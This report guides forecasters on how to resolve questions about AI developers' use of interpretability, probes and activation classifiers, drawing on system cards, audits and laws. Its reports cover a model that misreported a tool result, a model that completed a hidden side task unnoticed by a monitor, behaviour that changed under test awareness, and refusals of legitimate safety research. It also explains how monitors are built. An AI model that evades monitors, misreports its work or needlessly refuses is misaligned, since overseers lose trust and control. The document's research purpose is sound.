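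The wording must include "other fine-tuning" because most experiments on steering and concept removal used example answers, not preference comparisons. Fitting a probe or retraining a copied layer doesn't count as fine-tuning here because it leaves the monitored model unchanged, so retrained last layers are classified as internals-based. Neither an external classifier used alone nor inoculation prompting without preference training belongs to any of the three groups.

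The question also needs a clause on how hybrids count:

A hybrid method counts as a use of model internals if the developer states that the step using internals affected the training of a released model or can affect how users' requests are handled. It also counts as preference optimisation if it trains the model on preference judgements. If a question allows only one category per method, a hybrid method counts only as a hybrid.

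Under this clause, a reward that combined preferences with a probe's score would count as both preference optimisation and a use of internals in a question about which methods are in use. A cascade of a probe and an external classifier would count as a use of internals but not as preference optimisation. If a developer searched its preference data for bad features and then changed nothing, the search would count as an internals-based audit, and the training would still count as preference-based.

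The optimist and the sceptic should each give one probability with hybrids included and another with them excluded. If the optimist says 90% and 30%, and the sceptic says 80% and 20%, they differ by only 10 points under either definition, so they disagree much more about whether hybrids count as interpretability tools than about what developers will do.

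## System cards and safety reports as evidence of use

The rule for counting hybrids depends on what a developer says about its own methods, and most of those statements appear in system cards. A card is good evidence that a developer used a method if the developer names the method and the model and explains what it did. Inventing a probe would be a needless risk, since employees or outside testers could expose the lie. A card is weaker evidence of how well the method worked, because the developer usually chose the tests, and weaker still as evidence that the developer did not use a method.

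### Four kinds of mention

Some mentions of interpretability refer only to background research, which a developer cites or hopes to do but hasn't applied to the model in question. In *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of its safety work on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stresses the importance of developing ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning. This is a research aim, so it should not count as a use of model internals.

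A pre-release test examines the model itself and ends before customers depend on it. A live safeguard runs on customers' requests and at least logs misuse for staff to act on. A shadow deployment doesn't qualify as a live safeguard because staff don't act on the misuse it detects.

A safeguard is credited if the developer's stated risk conclusion depends on it. A resolver can check this by deleting the passage about the safeguard and seeing whether the developer's written argument still supports its conclusion. The probes on Claude Mythos Preview count as credited because the only other main protection against cyber misuse was restricted access.

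A pre-release test can't be a credited safeguard because it doesn't protect anyone after release. A developer can still rely on the test's result when deciding to release a model. The same deletion check applies in that case.

### What Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 200 pages long. In it, Anthropic reports training the model with reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, which is enough to establish that it used preference optimisation. The interpretability work is mainly in the alignment assessment, where researchers used it to explain strange behaviour seen in other tests.

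The team had three main tools. One was a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Another was the attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. The third was the activation oracle, a copy of the model fine-tuned to describe activations in words.

In one case, the team gave the model a tool that returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected a lie. The attribution graph instead suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result had overridden the tool's. But deception features were also active just after the model gave its answer, and the oracle described the response as deceptive. Anthropic concluded that the model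 hadn't changed the number in order to deceive, but had then registered its own report as misleading.

The tools also helped explain why the model refused some legitimate requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic had reduced these refusals from about 60% in the previous generation to 14%. In a typical remaining case, features for harmful requests were active on the user's prompt, before the model began to answer. This is evidence that the model misjudged the request rather than invented an excuse.

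During training, the team monitored selected features on a fraction of the transcripts. They found that one class of features for awareness of being tested was active for genuine reasons in about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts, which helped them identify which training tasks made the model suspicious.

The steering experiment addressed the worry that a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. The researchers derived a direction from pairs of prompts, in which one prompt indicated a test and the other a real conversation, and steered against it at every layer. They set the strength to about a tenth of the typical activation size in the middle layer, roughly the most they could use before the output began to degrade. They tried four of these directions, plus random ones built from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

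Only one of the four directions had much effect on behaviour. Steering against it moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator. The steered model still misbehaved less than an unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its misbehaviour stayed near zero in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Scores on two sets of biology questions didn't change, so the experiment gave no sign that the model had been hiding its knowledge.

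Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in misuse. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as likely to suspect a test when the attempt is real. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Finally, the team used the oracle to check whether steering had removed the model's awareness of the test or only stopped the model from mentioning it. In the blackmail scenario, steering nearly eliminated the mentions and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, though the rate of unspoken awareness remained fairly high. Some commentary has described this reduction as small, which is a good reason for a resolver to read the card itself.

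The rate may be inflated, though. The team sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any token mentioned a test. If each description had an independent 2% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the team would count the model as aware in 64% of transcripts even if it never was.

All of this is clearly pre-release testing, but it is harder to tell whether the release depended on it. Anthropic lists the evidence it used to choose the model's safety level: automated evaluations, trials of how much the model helps people, expert attempts to break it and third-party assessments. Interpretability is not on the list. To judge whether the model could automate AI research, the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its employees.

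Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published shortly after the release, gives interpretability a larger role. The report concerns the risk that Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, a risk Anthropic judges "very low but not negligible". One of its main claims is that the alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous, consistently pursued goals. Anthropic bases this claim on simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of pilot use, and external testing.

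Interpretability is one of four sources on that list, so the conclusion relies on it only in part. One of the other three also provides less evidence than the list suggests. Apollo Research, an outside tester, declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. Two careful resolvers could disagree about whether Anthropic "relied on" interpretability here, so a question that uses those words should specify whether partial reliance counts.

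### The latest documents

OpenAI has made a much clearer statement about a live product. In its system card for GPT-5.6, it says that it serves two models in that family, Sol and Terra, with new "activation classifiers" for sensitive domains. These classifiers are effectively activation probes, and they can intervene while the model is in use as well as monitor it.

The evidence is less direct for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers its first with a critical level of cyber capability. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes adding activation classifiers to GPT-5.6's defences against cyber misuse and "building upon these improvements" for Astra. OpenAI would be unlikely to remove a working layer of defence from a more dangerous model, so Astra probably has the classifiers too. OpenAI justifies the release by the safeguards as a whole, including the model's own training to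 refuse, so the classifiers are at most part of the justification.

Astra also has a second system that monitors the model itself for misbehaviour. The *Safety overview* describes it as parallel to OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the internal version, in which activation classifiers run at every token the model generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that the whole system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. The later stages presumably account for most of that.

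A resolver should leave open whether activation classifiers are also used to detect misbehaviour in the public product. "Parallel" systems need not be identical, and in *Path to Astra* OpenAI describes the public system as classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions, which a monitor could do from text alone.

| Document | Use of internals | Purpose | Kind of mention | Did the stated decision rely on it? |
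|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 card | Features, attribution graphs, oracles, steering | Explain odd behaviour; study awareness of tests | Pre-release test | Absent from the listed grounds for the safety level |
| Opus 4.6 Sabotage Risk Report | Interpretability investigations | Look for dangerous goals | Pre-release test | In part, as one of four sources |
| GPT-5.6 card | Activation classifiers on Sol and Terra | Detect and interrupt misuse in sensitive domains | Live safeguard | Yes, as part of a combined set of safeguards |
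| *Path to Astra* | Activation classifiers, inherited from GPT-5.6 | Detect cyber misuse | Probably a live safeguard | Only through the safeguards as a whole |
| *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra | None named | – | Background research | No |
| *Pacing model development* | Activation classifiers on internal runs | Detect unauthorised actions | Internal monitoring, outside the four kinds | Yes, for training and testing; not for release |
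| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Muse Spark and Grok 4.7 cards | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

A forecaster should leave the last row blank in their records until someone has checked each developer's documents. Entering NO for all four would make internals-based methods look rarer than they may be.

### Why silence is weak evidence

A forecaster who read only the *Safety overview* would find no mention of probes. The overview is a short summary, and OpenAI refers readers to the full system card for more. Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident that a developer uses a probe, and assumes that a developer with a probe would leave it out of a short overview 70% of the time but out of a full card only 20% of the time. Finding no mention of a probe in the overview should then lower the forecaster's confidence to 62%, while finding none in the card should instead lower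 it to 32%.

A developer can also describe a safeguard by referring to another document. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI writes that it has implemented the same safeguards as in the earlier card. A resolver who searched only the update for "activation classifier" could miss them, so the resolution criteria should cover any document the card refers to.

Developers have reasons both to omit interpretability work from these reports and to include it. A company might not disclose a probe because attackers who know about it can try to evade it. It might also describe a minor experiment at length because interpretability makes a good impression.

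### Redaction and outside review

Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of the *Sabotage Risk Report* because they could help people misuse the model or were commercially sensitive. It gave the full text to an internal team and some external reviewers and asked them to comment on the redactions.

One of those reviewers was METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five redactions, four of which Anthropic had labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found these labels broadly fair, though one of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. It judged that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though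 it thought part of one passage could have been published with little downside.

That helps a resolver, who otherwise couldn't tell whether the missing text contradicted the rest. METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers filled gaps in the public version. For example, Anthropic had used a model to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power, and wrote that the scan had failed on "a small minority" of them. METR reports that it failed on 4%, and that people at Anthropic had done a basic check that these environments didn't look more worrying than the others.

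Anthropic had also reported that Opus 4.6, when it could reason in private, completed a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing 46% of the time. In the correspondence, Anthropic told METR something that readers of the card could not have known: its experiments of this kind had methodological problems, and the model probably performed worse than reported. The card's list of corrections, which runs to 6 March 2026, includes a change of 0.1 percentage points to a benchmark score but nothing about this. METR became slightly less worried about sabotage and slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

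METR agreed that the alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals, the claim that rests partly on interpretability, and considered the information behind it sufficient. But it was uncertain about the next claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The model might have recognised the tests as artificial. METR wanted a deeper analysis of how that affected the model's behaviour, so Anthropic's steering experiment had evidently not settled the question.

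This is limited confirmation. METR assessed Anthropic's reasoning and evidence, and doesn't describe repeating any of the interpretability work. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, a power METR hopes will be removed in future. The only redaction reworded one minor point. The veto matters more when it stops a review from being published, because a forecaster who counts only published reviews may miss the unfavourable ones.

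For a question about probes, a similar reviewer could inspect the developer's logs and state which models a probe covers, what share of their traffic it monitors, and what happens when it flags something. Resolution criteria should accept such a statement if the reviewer says what non-public evidence they saw and whether the developer could have blocked publication.

### Versions and changing formats

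A question about the Opus 4.6 system card should cite section numbers, because page numbers differ between versions of the card and section numbers don't. At least three versions exist. Anthropic's launch version has no list of changes, the second lists changes from 6 and 10 February 2026, and the third adds others from 17 February and 6 March. Adding the list moved everything after it by one page, so the steering experiment starts on page 147 of the launch version and page 148 of the others. Similarly, a sentence that METR quotes from page 145 is on page 144 of the launch version.

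The listed changes range from benchmark scores to the capitalisation of footnotes. None concerns interpretability, but one could change how a question resolves. In the launch copy, Anthropic said it had committed to writing sabotage reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Later copies have "all future frontier models", which Anthropic says was its original commitment. A model that outperformed Opus 4.5 but wasn't at the frontier would require a report under the launch wording but not under the later one.

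Other edits concern safeguards directly. On 24 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) updated its GPT-5.5 card with more information about safeguards for API customers. A question about those safeguards might have resolved differently the day before. OpenAI also published a card for the GPT-5.6 preview and planned an updated version for general release.

The names and formats of these documents change too. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 was a "Sabotage Risk Report", but thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes a later Anthropic card that refers to an "Alignment Risk Update" for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists full cards alongside addenda and dated updates, and GPT-6.1 Terra appears as an addendum to the Astra card. If a question required a "system card" for GPT-6.1 Terra, forecasters could disagree about whether an addendum counts. A safer question would accept any document in which the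 developer reports on the model's safety, whatever its title.

The writer should also decide which version counts. The launch version is easy to identify but excludes later corrections. The last version before the deadline includes them, but the developer might replace it before the resolver looks. Saving a copy on the deadline solves this and takes almost no effort.

### If a developer stops publishing

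A developer could stop issuing cards, or issue much shorter ones, unless a law required otherwise. For a question about whether a developer uses a probe at the end of 2028, the following wording covers that case:

> The resolver uses the developer's safety documents for its most capable generally available model on 31 December 2028, in the latest versions dated on or before that day, and any documents they refer to. If these don't settle the question, the resolver may use another written statement by the developer, a filing with a court or regulator, or a published report by an outside reviewer who saw non-public evidence. A statement about an earlier model counts only if the developer has said it also applies to this one. If no source settles the question by 31 March 2029, the resolver annuls it.

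The clause about earlier models matters because a developer might not refit its probe for a new model. The three extra months allow time for reviews like METR's, which went to Anthropic for clearance about three weeks after the work began.

If the question asks whether the developer has disclosed a probe, the last sentence should make it resolve NO when the developer publishes no safety document, since the developer has then not disclosed one. Annulment suits a question about whether the developer uses a probe, although the forecasts then apply only if the developer publishes. Forecasts on a companion question, asking whether the developer will publish a safety document for its most capable model in 2028, would show how likely that condition is to be met.

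## Keyword counts, relabelling and safety-washing

The word "interpretability" in a document is a poor guide to whether a developer uses a model's internals. A question writer may still prefer to count every document that contains the word, because reading a developer's documents this closely can take hours, and anyone can repeat a word search and get the same result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 40 safety documents describe a real internals-based safeguard. The keyword appears in 18 documents, including 7 of those 10. A search for it has a precision of 39% (7 of the 18 hits describe a real safeguard) and a recall of 70% (it finds 7 of the 10 documents that do).

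A forecaster who trusted the search would think that 45% of the documents described such a safeguard, when the true share is 25%. The search wrongly counts 11 of the 30 documents without a safeguard (a = 0.37) and misses 3 of the 10 with one (b = 0.3). If those error rates stayed the same, it would show only about a third (1 − a − b) of any change in the true share. For example, if the number of documents with a safeguard doubled to 20 of the 40, the search would find about 21 documents instead of 18.

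Counting every use of the word would be worse, because the total depends on how much a developer writes. A long account of one pre-release experiment could contain the word 50 times, while a sentence about a probe that scores every request might not contain it at all.

### Safeguards without the word, and the word without safeguards

A keyword search can miss a real safeguard. In the Constitutional Classifiers++ paper, Cunningham and colleagues describe a linear probe on Claude's activations, but they call it a classifier and don't appear to use the word "interpretability". A search for the stem "interpretab" would find the paper, but only because they describe some disguised outputs as "uninterpretable". In a post about the same system, Anthropic calls the probe "a technique that builds on our interpretability research". Whether this safeguard counts would therefore depend on which document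 the resolver searched.

Kramár and colleagues list "Interpretability" among the keywords of their paper on Gemini's probes, but they introduce the probes as monitoring and misuse mitigation. OpenAI uses the term "activation classifiers". In a 2025 summary of its work on monitoring with less compute, Anthropic describes linear probing as using "lightweight classifiers on the model's internal representations".

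A keyword count can produce a false hit when a developer mentions interpretability as a research aim or says that it didn't use any. The developer may also use the word for the explanations a product gives its users, or for reading a model's chain of thought, which is the text of its reasoning, not its activations. Some interpretability researchers work with text too. Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommend trying the simplest methods first, and they list prompting and reading the chain of thought alongside steering and probing. The team could solve a problem with prompts alone and properly report it as interpretability work.

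### What "interpretability" and "mechanistic" cover

Researchers don't agree on what counts as interpretability, and the word "mechanistic" has made the disagreement worse. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of "mechanistic interpretability". Some methods a resolver is likely to encounter count under one definition but not another.

| Use of the term | Circuit with a tested causal role | Linear probe on users' requests | Reading the chain of thought |
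|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical: finds causal mechanisms inside the model | Yes | No | No |
| Broad technical: describes activations or weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural: comes from the community that uses the name | Depends who did it | Depends who did it | Depends who did it |
| Broad cultural: any interpretability research on AI | Yes | Yes | Arguably |

One finding that meets the narrow technical definition explains how a model continues "ABABA" with "B". Some of the model's components detect an earlier "A", and others detect what followed it. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires explaining the whole causal path from input to output. That would exclude this finding, which doesn't explain how the model recognised a repeating pattern. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also requires explanations to be causal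 and falsifiable, to distinguish mechanistic interpretability from research on the concepts a model represents.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the mechanistic community has since adopted similar methods. They also note that a popular 2022 guide by Nanda counted the technique of activation patching as mechanistic, but not a paper that used it to edit a model.

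A plain linear probe is a borderline case of interpretability. It reads activations, but fitting it is ordinary supervised learning, and a probe that predicts harm well doesn't show that the model itself uses the information. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) classifies probes as measurement and steering as intervention, and testing a causal claim requires an intervention.

A probe can score well when there is nothing meaningful to find. In one kind of control task, researchers give each word a random label and train a probe to predict it. A linear probe that reads d numbers can generally fit any labels on d + 1 examples, so with 4,096 activations it can memorise labels for 4,097 words. If the test uses the same words, the probe can score well from memorisation alone. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites such results as a reason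 not to rely only on probe accuracy.

This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to know what a model represents. It matters less to a developer, who mainly needs the probe to flag new harmful requests. But a probe that relies on an accidental pattern may fail when attackers change their wording.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* counts probing and steering as "lightweight interpretability tools". *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that when researchers judge such work against simpler methods, they select for whatever beats those methods rather than for what produces understanding. A resolver can't settle this disagreement, and a forecasting question shouldn't require it.

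### Safety-washing and the 2024 study

A developer might also choose a word because it sounds good. In *Safetywashing*, Scholl (2022) proposed that name, by analogy with greenwashing, for presenting AI work as more helpful to safety than it is. *Safetywashing* opens with the oil company Chevron, which spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve compared with the many millions it spends advertising it. A milder example is hotel signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed. Scholl guesses that these signs do slightly more good than harm, and is sure that some of the people who put them up are sincere.

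Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a paper with the same main title, tested whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and rescaled each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This gave a table B with one row per model. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, the first principal component, PC₁. It accounted for 71% of the variation. Model i's general ability is its score on this combination:

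capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, then compared the models' ranking on each one with the models' ranking by capabilities score. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 100% if they are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

| Intended subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
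| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Matching human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs, English | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities. The exact cutoff deserves little weight because, with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%.

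They also found that the Brier score can mislead when used to compare how well models judge their own uncertainty. Across language models, it correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1%. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. One that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence has a penalty of 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the second model scores better only because it is more accurate.

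The study shows that a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one, but not that developers do so deliberately. Ren and colleagues suggest three causes, which they didn't test: people assume that work by safety teams is safety work, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants. The study left out transparency, the area closest to interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

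A safety property can be real even if its benchmark scores correlate highly with model capabilities. Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark can measure something valuable that improves as models become more capable, but they argue that safety researchers should then work on problems that will persist.

Ren and colleagues call the underlying mistake a jangle fallacy, which means treating two things as different because they have different names. The reverse mistake, which psychologists call a jingle fallacy, is treating two things as the same because they share a name. Keyword searches lead to both mistakes because they miss the probe that a developer calls a classifier and count chain-of-thought reading as interpretability.

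Later research on benchmarks has found that shared names can mislead too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks with the same capability label tended to rank models similarly, but those that shared the label "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" often had correlations near or below zero. The benchmarks may still be good, since a concept such as bias may have several dimensions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether even a model's tendency to decline harmful requests is a single thing that a benchmark can measure.

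*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) points out that Ren and colleagues measured a broad overlap with capability and did not rerun AI agents under matched conditions. It also notes that validity belongs to a particular use of a score, not to the test itself. Likewise, counting mentions of "interpretability" is a valid way to study developers' vocabulary, but not to find out which safeguards they use.

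### Credit or ordinary drift

Developers have some reason to describe their work as interpretability, because the word attracts interest. The best evidence comes from academia, where Saphra and Wiegreffe describe millions of dollars in charitable grants, and language researchers who had studied model internals for years before they adopted the "mechanistic" label. Anthropic's two accounts of its probe are also consistent with this motive, since "interpretability" appears in the post for a wide audience but apparently not in the technical paper. But a company determined to get credit would probably have used the word in both, and the post's description is accurate.

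Vocabulary can also change without any such motive. Saphra and Wiegreffe think it "may have been inevitable" that a term for causal mechanisms would spread to any inspection of a model's internals, because nobody can reverse-engineer a network without looking inside. Smith acknowledges that the Google DeepMind team's new scope "includes much non-mech interp work" and defends it as the natural way for such researchers to have an impact. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains the same change by the wish to work on safety problems in today's models. These are research reasons, although the people giving them also benefit from keeping a popular label.

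On this evidence, ordinary drift explains most of the confusion at least as well as a pursuit of credit. The count is wrong either way, so a resolver doesn't need to know the motive. The question writer should still worry about it, because once a question depends on one word, a developer can add that word to a document with almost no effort.

### Criteria based on function

A better criterion describes what the system does:

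> A document counts if the developer states that a system, whatever its name, read or changed particular activations or weights inside a named model, and explains how they used the result.

"Particular" excludes ordinary training. A question about live safeguards should add that the system ran on users' requests.

The writer should also fix a list of terms in advance, so that nobody can argue about them once the documents are out.

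| Term in the document | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Activation probe, activation classifier, sparse autoencoder, steering vector | Include if the developer applied it to the named model |
| Classifier, monitor, safeguard | Look for a statement of what it reads; without one, record "unclear" |
| Probe, steer | Check the meaning, since testers "probe" a model with questions and users "steer" it with instructions |
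| Chain-of-thought monitoring, explanations for users | Exclude unless they draw on activations |
| Interpretability research, future plans | Exclude |

Readers use the list to find relevant passages and the definition to decide whether they count. Suppose a search for all these terms finds 30 of the 40 documents in the earlier example, including all 10 with a real safeguard. If readers then accept 9 of those 10 and wrongly accept 1 of the other 20, precision and recall are both 90%, and the factor 1 − a − b rises from 0.33 to 0.87.

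Requiring a description has a precedent. In a comment on Scholl's post, Dan H recommended that researchers who claim their paper reduces existential risk from AI complete a questionnaire explaining how. But a determined author can write such an explanation for almost any paper. Claims about what a safeguard reads and what happens when it flags something are narrower, and an employee or auditor could contradict them. If a document omits these details, the resolver can use the same fallback sources as for an unclear system card.

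Two people should read each document without seeing each other's answers or the current forecasts. Where possible, someone should first remove the developer's name, because a reader who thinks of Anthropic as an interpretability company may judge its documents more leniently. A third reader can settle disagreements. If each reader misreads 10% of documents and their mistakes are independent, the final answer will be wrong for only 2.8%. But all three could misread a vague sentence in the same way, so they should publish the passage behind each decision and how often they agreed.

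## Laws, codes of practice and audits as evidence of use

A developer chooses what to put in a voluntary system card but has less choice about a report that a law requires. Forecasters might therefore hope that recent AI laws will make the missing facts public by the end of 2028. A question writer needs to know whether each law mentions interpretability or model internals, and also whether it requires developers to disclose anything that could resolve a forecast, since a law can do one without the other.

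### Four kinds of legal reference

Legal texts can bear on internals-based methods in four ways:

- **Funding research.** A government pays for work on interpretability. Developers don't have to do anything.
- **Listing internals as an option.** A code names access to activations as something an evaluator may need.
- **Requiring a safeguard to work.** A developer must show that its protection withstands attack, whatever method it uses.
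- **Mandating internals-based checks.** A developer must, for example, search a model's activations for signs of deception before releasing it.

Only a requirement to use interpretability tools would be good evidence that developers use them, and even then some might not comply. No AI law or code of practice is confirmed to contain such a requirement.

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei argued against mandating interpretability because the methods were so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. Amodei runs a company that such a law would bind, but his objection was reasonable for the "MRI for AI" he had in mind. It is weaker for an activation probe, which a regulator could define in a sentence. Still, a regulator who wants to stop requests about biological weapons has little reason to require a probe if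 an external classifier stops as many.

The case for examining a model's internals is stronger for outside evaluators. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, argue that evaluators need to look beyond a model's inputs and outputs to uncover hidden risks and check whether it complies with the rules.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. The European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's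 *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

An appendix to the Code's safety chapter requires that the teams evaluating a model have adequate access to it, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations". The same standard applies to independent external evaluators. The chapter doesn't appear to use the word "interpretability".

Lawyers could argue about how optional this is. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", so evaluators who couldn't test for deception without activations might be entitled to see them. But the developer would only have to provide access, and nobody would have to train a probe or run one on customers' requests.

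The Code also lists eight examples of safety mitigations, including filtering inputs and outputs, fine-tuning a model to refuse, and making its chain of thought more transparent. None of them mentions activations or weights. Any mitigation must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the more a developer's risk decision depends on a mitigation, the more thoroughly the developer must test it. A probe could meet these requirements, but so could an external classifier.

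The Code's disclosure rules are more useful, at least to the regulator. A developer must normally give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report must describe the model's training method and "all safety mitigations implemented", along with their limitations. The developer can redact it only if national security law requires this, and must usually send an update at least every six months for its most capable models. A Model Report ought to reveal a live probe used against a systemic risk, and the AI Office can ask for more detail.

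Forecasters will see much less, because the developer has to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary gives "high-level descriptions" of the mitigations and leaves out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. A safeguard that the Model Report describes as a linear probe on a particular layer could appear in the summary as "a classifier".

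The Code also requires developers to let some independent evaluators study models after release, and developers generally can't delay or block publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. This is better than the veto Anthropic had over METR's review. The Code's list of what these evaluators receive includes the model and its chain of thought but not its activations or the developer's monitoring logs, so they may be unable to tell whether a probe was running.

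### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 makes more information public than the Code but requires less detail. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations". With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken to fulfil the framework.

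None of these duties specifies a technical method. If a developer promises "strong safeguards against misuse" in its framework, it can report that it applied them without revealing whether they analyze activations or text.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban makes a developer's claim to run a probe somewhat more credible, but it doesn't make the absence of a probe from a report more informative, because leaving one out isn't obviously misleading.

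Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. These summaries could cover safeguards such as the activation classifiers that OpenAI runs on its internal training. But the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so a resolver couldn't obtain them through a records request.

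California's governor approved two more laws on 9 September 2026, both about auditors. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Each will report yearly on its "standards and methodologies", according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A verifier could list activation analysis among its methods without having used it on any company's model, and no developer has to hire a verifier. GovBuddy's summary describes a new state commission that isn't in the final text, so resolvers have good reason to read the statute itself. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, but the audit reports go to the audited company, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

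New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the New York, California and Illinois laws as sharing a core template. Illinois adds a mandatory annual audit. New York originally passed a similar requirement, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

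| Text | Latest confirmed status | Relevant words | Reference to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Published July 2025; voluntary | "access to model activations"; "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Optional for evaluators; safeguards must work whatever their method |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | "the effectiveness of mitigations" | None in its disclosure duties |
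| California SB 813 | Approved 9 September 2026; takes effect January 2027 | "standards and methodologies" | None |
| California AB 1405 | Approved 9 September 2026 | None on safeguards in the official digest | None in the official digest |
| New York RAISE Act | Due to take effect January 2027 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; audits from 2028 | "high-level summary" | Unconfirmed |
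| US AI Action Plan | Published July 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### Why a legal reference can leave practice unchanged

Suppose a question asks whether any major AI law or code will refer to interpretability or model internals by the end of 2028. It would already resolve YES because the Code mentions activations, even if no evaluator ever asks for access to them. Requiring a new reference wouldn't help much, since a lawmaker could meet that requirement by copying the phrase into another text or setting aside money for interpretability research.

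As a made-up example, such a reference might appear in 95% of the futures in which developers rely heavily on internals-based methods and in 85% of those in which they don't. Someone who thought heavy reliance was 50% likely should then raise that only to 53% if the question resolves YES.

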